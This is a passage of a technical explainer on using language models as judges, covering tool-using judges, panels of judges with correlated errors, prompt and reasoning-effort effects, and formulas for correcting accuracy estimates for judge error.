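| Long factual answers | GPT-4o, short prompt | 63% | 81% |
| Long factual answers | GPT-4o, detailed prompt | 78% | 80% |
| Competition code | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 31% | 71% |
| Competition code | GPT-4o, detailed prompt | 38% | 72% |

On the factual pairs, the detailed prompt produced most of the improvement that the tools did. It included an instruction for GPT-4o to write its own answer before comparing the pair, which may have helped it recall the facts. The researchers made these pairs by taking two answers from GPT-4o-mini and adding errors to one, so GPT-4o may have known most of the facts. Search could help more with facts a judge never learned.

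Without tools, the judges did much worse than chance on the code pairs. The correct programs came with the benchmark and GPT-4 had written all the wrong ones, so the judges may have been choosing GPT-4's style. Running the code overcame any such preference, but the verdict was still wrong on more than a quarter of the pairs. One reason may be that the judge still has to know what a program should output to tell whether the result is correct.

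Tools did not always help. On 116 grade-school math problems that GPT-4o had failed, judges with tools were right only about 56% of the time, and a judge with the detailed prompt and no tools did better than all of them. Code can confirm that a multiplication is right, but the judge may have chosen the wrong numbers to multiply. On another math benchmark, judges with tools did better than those with the detailed prompt. On easy coding tasks, where GPT-4-style judges were already more than 97% accurate, tools lowered accuracy by up to nine points.

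Findeis and colleagues also read 30 of the system's mistakes. It had picked the wrong tool in 9 of them, and in 18 the judge was wrong both with and without tools. These judges date from 2023 and 2024, and newer models are probably better at using tools, so the sizes of the gains and losses are out of date.

Training can teach a judge when to use a tool. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing Agentic Reasoning in LLM Judges via Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning*, trained small judges to write and run code while comparing answers. A correct verdict earned the full reward only if the code ran without errors in at most three attempts. On questions about safety or general helpfulness, the judge had to reach its verdict without code. The trained judges' largest gains on the seven benchmarks, compared with judges that only reasoned in text, were 7.7% in pairwise grading and 6.4%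 in single grading.

Search can't help a judge if no retrieved text contains the answer, as with the statistics computed across hundreds of papers in the solar-cell study. A tool that could query the database of device records might have supplied those statistics.

### Panels of judges

Some developers ask several judges and take the majority verdict. This works well if the judges make their mistakes on different questions. Three judges that are each right 70% of the time, with independent errors, have a majority that is right more often:

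0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.784

If nine judges are each right 70% of the time, independently of one another, their majority is right about 90% of the time. The gain is smaller if 20% of the questions mislead every judge in the same way. Each judge could then be right on 87.5% of the other questions, independently of the rest, and still be right 70% of the time overall. The majority of three such judges would be right on about 77% of all questions, and the majority of nine on about 80%. Adding more judges could not raise this above 80%, because they would all get the misleading questions wrong.

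Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how close real judges come to independence. Nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, decided whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The label for each of the 1,000 items was the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.391. A standard formula from survey statistics turns this into a number of independent votes:

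effective votes = judges / (1 + (judges − 1) × correlation) = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.2

At this correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be equivalent to only about 2.6 independent votes. When all nine judges agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time.

Some of these shared errors may be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences that most of the crowd read differently. Ambiguity can't explain all of them, because the panel was worth only 2.7 votes even on items where at least 80% of the people agreed. On 1,000 pairs from RewardBench, it was worth 2.0.

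The table compares the panel with its best member on the four sets of items.

| Items | Majority of nine | Best single judge |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence pairs, first set | 72.0% | 71.8% |
| Sentence pairs, second set | 77.7% | 84.2% |
| Choosing the likelier explanation | 88.7% | 91.2% |
| RewardBench | 92.7% | 95.5% |

A developer without labels can't tell which judge is best. On the first set, the nine judges were right 67.5% of the time on average, and the panel beat that average by 4.5 points. A panel can therefore protect a developer from picking a poor judge, even though it rarely beats the best one.

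Judges from different companies were hardly more independent than judges from the same company. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were the most strongly correlated pair, at 0.60. Step-by-step reasoning raised the average correlation to 0.456 and lowered the panel's accuracy to 69.2%. Giving more weight to the more accurate judges barely helped.

Models also share mistakes when they answer questions themselves. Kohli reports that in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, a 2025 study of more than 350 models, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on some benchmarks. The study also found that more accurate models, and models from the same developer, shared more of their errors. On the legal questions in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.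 A majority of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions and the best single model on 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4%. A judge that works out answers itself will carry these shared mistakes into its verdicts.

Averaging judges' scores works better when the judges err in opposite directions. Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026), in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, had ten models rate how positive or how toxic sentences were. Some models consistently rated too high and others too low. Averaging the ratings of three different models reduced the typical bias by 35% to 37%, or only a few hundredths of a point on a seven-point scale.

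### Prompt detail and reasoning effort

The same October 2026 study tested how much the prompt and the amount of reasoning matter when a judge marks answers correct or incorrect. Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 600 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of expert-level problems. Ten models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5 and Kimi K3, then graded its answers using three prompts and two levels of reasoning effort, for a total of 60 combinations. Every judge saw the correct answer.

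The judges were right 96.5% of the time on average. On 47 ambiguous items, where fewer than 90% of the combinations agreed, they were right only 64.4% of the time. The best model on these items, GPT-OSS-120B, was right on 81% and the worst, Gemini 3.7 Flash, on 34%.

The overall figure is probably too high. When at least 90% of the combinations agreed on an item, Vaugrante and Hagendorff used the majority verdict as the label. People labelled only the remaining 47 items. All 60 combinations agreed on 429 items, so those verdicts automatically counted as correct, even if every judge had misread the reference in the same way.

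Longer prompts hardly changed accuracy, but they changed which mistakes the judges made. The longest prompt contained grading rules, a list of steps and 14 examples. The counts below come from the study's published error rates, with about 12,000 verdicts per prompt.

| Prompt | Accuracy | Wrong answers accepted | Correct answers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 96.6% | about 330 | about 76 |
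| Longest | 96.0% | about 249 | about 226 |

The longest prompt told judges to reject an answer for a single critical error in the reasoning, even if the final answer looked plausible, which probably explains some of the extra rejections. A developer comparing two prompts by accuracy alone would see almost no difference, although the number of correct answers rejected had roughly tripled.

Lowering the reasoning effort from medium to low changed average accuracy by only 0.1 points, whereas raising o3-mini's effort from low to high on JudgeBench had added ten points. This makes sense because the JudgeBench judges had to solve each problem themselves, while these judges only had to compare answers with the correct one they were given. Low effort is a reasonable way to save money when there is a good reference, but this study doesn't show that it is safe without one.

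### Correcting a score for the judge's errors

To recover a candidate's true accuracy from the share of answers a judge accepts, developers can use a formula that epidemiologists have long used to correct for errors in medical tests:

true rate = (observed rate + true negative rate − 1) / (true positive rate + true negative rate − 1)

Suppose a judge accepts 90% of correct answers and rejects 60% of incorrect ones. If it accepts 70% of a candidate's answers, the candidate's true accuracy is (0.7 + 0.6 − 1) / (0.9 + 0.6 − 1) = 0.3 / 0.5, or 60%.

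Now suppose the developer measured the true negative rate on easier problems and got 90%, with the same true positive rate. The formula gives 0.6 / 0.8, or 75%. This is fifteen points too high, compared with ten points for the uncorrected 70%.

#### Judges close to chance

If a judge accepts correct and incorrect answers equally often, the denominator is zero. It accepts the same share of answers however accurate the candidate is, so its verdicts carry no information about the candidate's accuracy.

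When a judge is only slightly better than chance, the formula greatly magnifies small errors. If the judge's true positive and true negative rates are both 55%, the denominator is 0.1. The formula then gives a true accuracy of 50% if the judge accepts 50% of the answers, 80% if it accepts 53%, and an impossible 110% if it accepts 56%. With 400 answers, chance alone typically moves the observed acceptance rate by about 2.5 percentage points, which changes the formula's result by about 25 points. Errors in the two estimated rates add to this uncertainty.

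#### Rates that change with the subject and the candidate

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) measured this denominator for two judges, two candidates and two subjects from MMLU-Pro. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a judge that performs at chance.

| Judge and subject | Answers by Gemma 3 12B | Answers by Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large, math | 0.40 | 0.52 |
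| Gemma 4 31B, math | 0.64 | 0.67 |
| Mistral Large, biology | 0.09 | 0.38 |
| Gemma 4 31B, biology | 0.18 | 0.53 |

Both judges did worse on biology than on math, possibly because they could re-derive many of the math answers but had to recall the biology, though two subjects are too few to establish this. Results also varied greatly with which model's answers were being judged. Mistral Large's value on Gemma 3's biology answers was low and may have been no better than chance (95% interval −0.06 to 0.25).

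A developer who measures a judge's error rates once and uses them for every candidate needs fewer labels, but Fiedler shows that this can reverse a comparison. In biology, it produced a confident estimate that the better candidate was worse.

The solar-cell study shows how this can happen. Judging without the correct answers, Claude Opus 5.5 put one system's accuracy at 66%, when it was really 53%. It had accepted 47% of the system's wrong answers, which implies that it accepted about 83% of the correct ones. With these rates, the formula gives the true 53%. But Opus 5.5 rejected about 90% of the wrong answers from the systems that retrieved text. Using that rate for the first system gives (0.66 + 0.9 − 1) / (0.83 + 0.9 − 1), or about 77%, which is much further from 53% than the uncorrected score.

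#### Labels from the target task

The safest labels come from the candidate and questions under test. Another method starts from these labels and uses the judge only to refine them:

estimate = share correct in the labelled sample + weight × (share the judge accepts overall − share it accepts in the labelled sample)

Suppose people find that 60% of a random sample of a candidate's answers are correct. The judge accepts 72% of that sample but 70% of all the answers, so the sample was probably slightly easier than the rest. With a weight of 0.5, the method subtracts half of this two-point difference, which gives an estimate of 59%. The method chooses the weight to make the estimate as precise as possible, so a judge little better than chance gets a weight near zero and the result depends almost entirely on the human labels. In Fiedler's simulations, this method stayed reliable as the judge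 got worse, while the correction formula with shared error rates did not.

Each candidate needs a new set of labels. Kohli cites a 2025 proof by Dorner, Nastl and Hardt that when a judge is no more capable than the candidate, no correction method can cut the number of labels needed by more than half.
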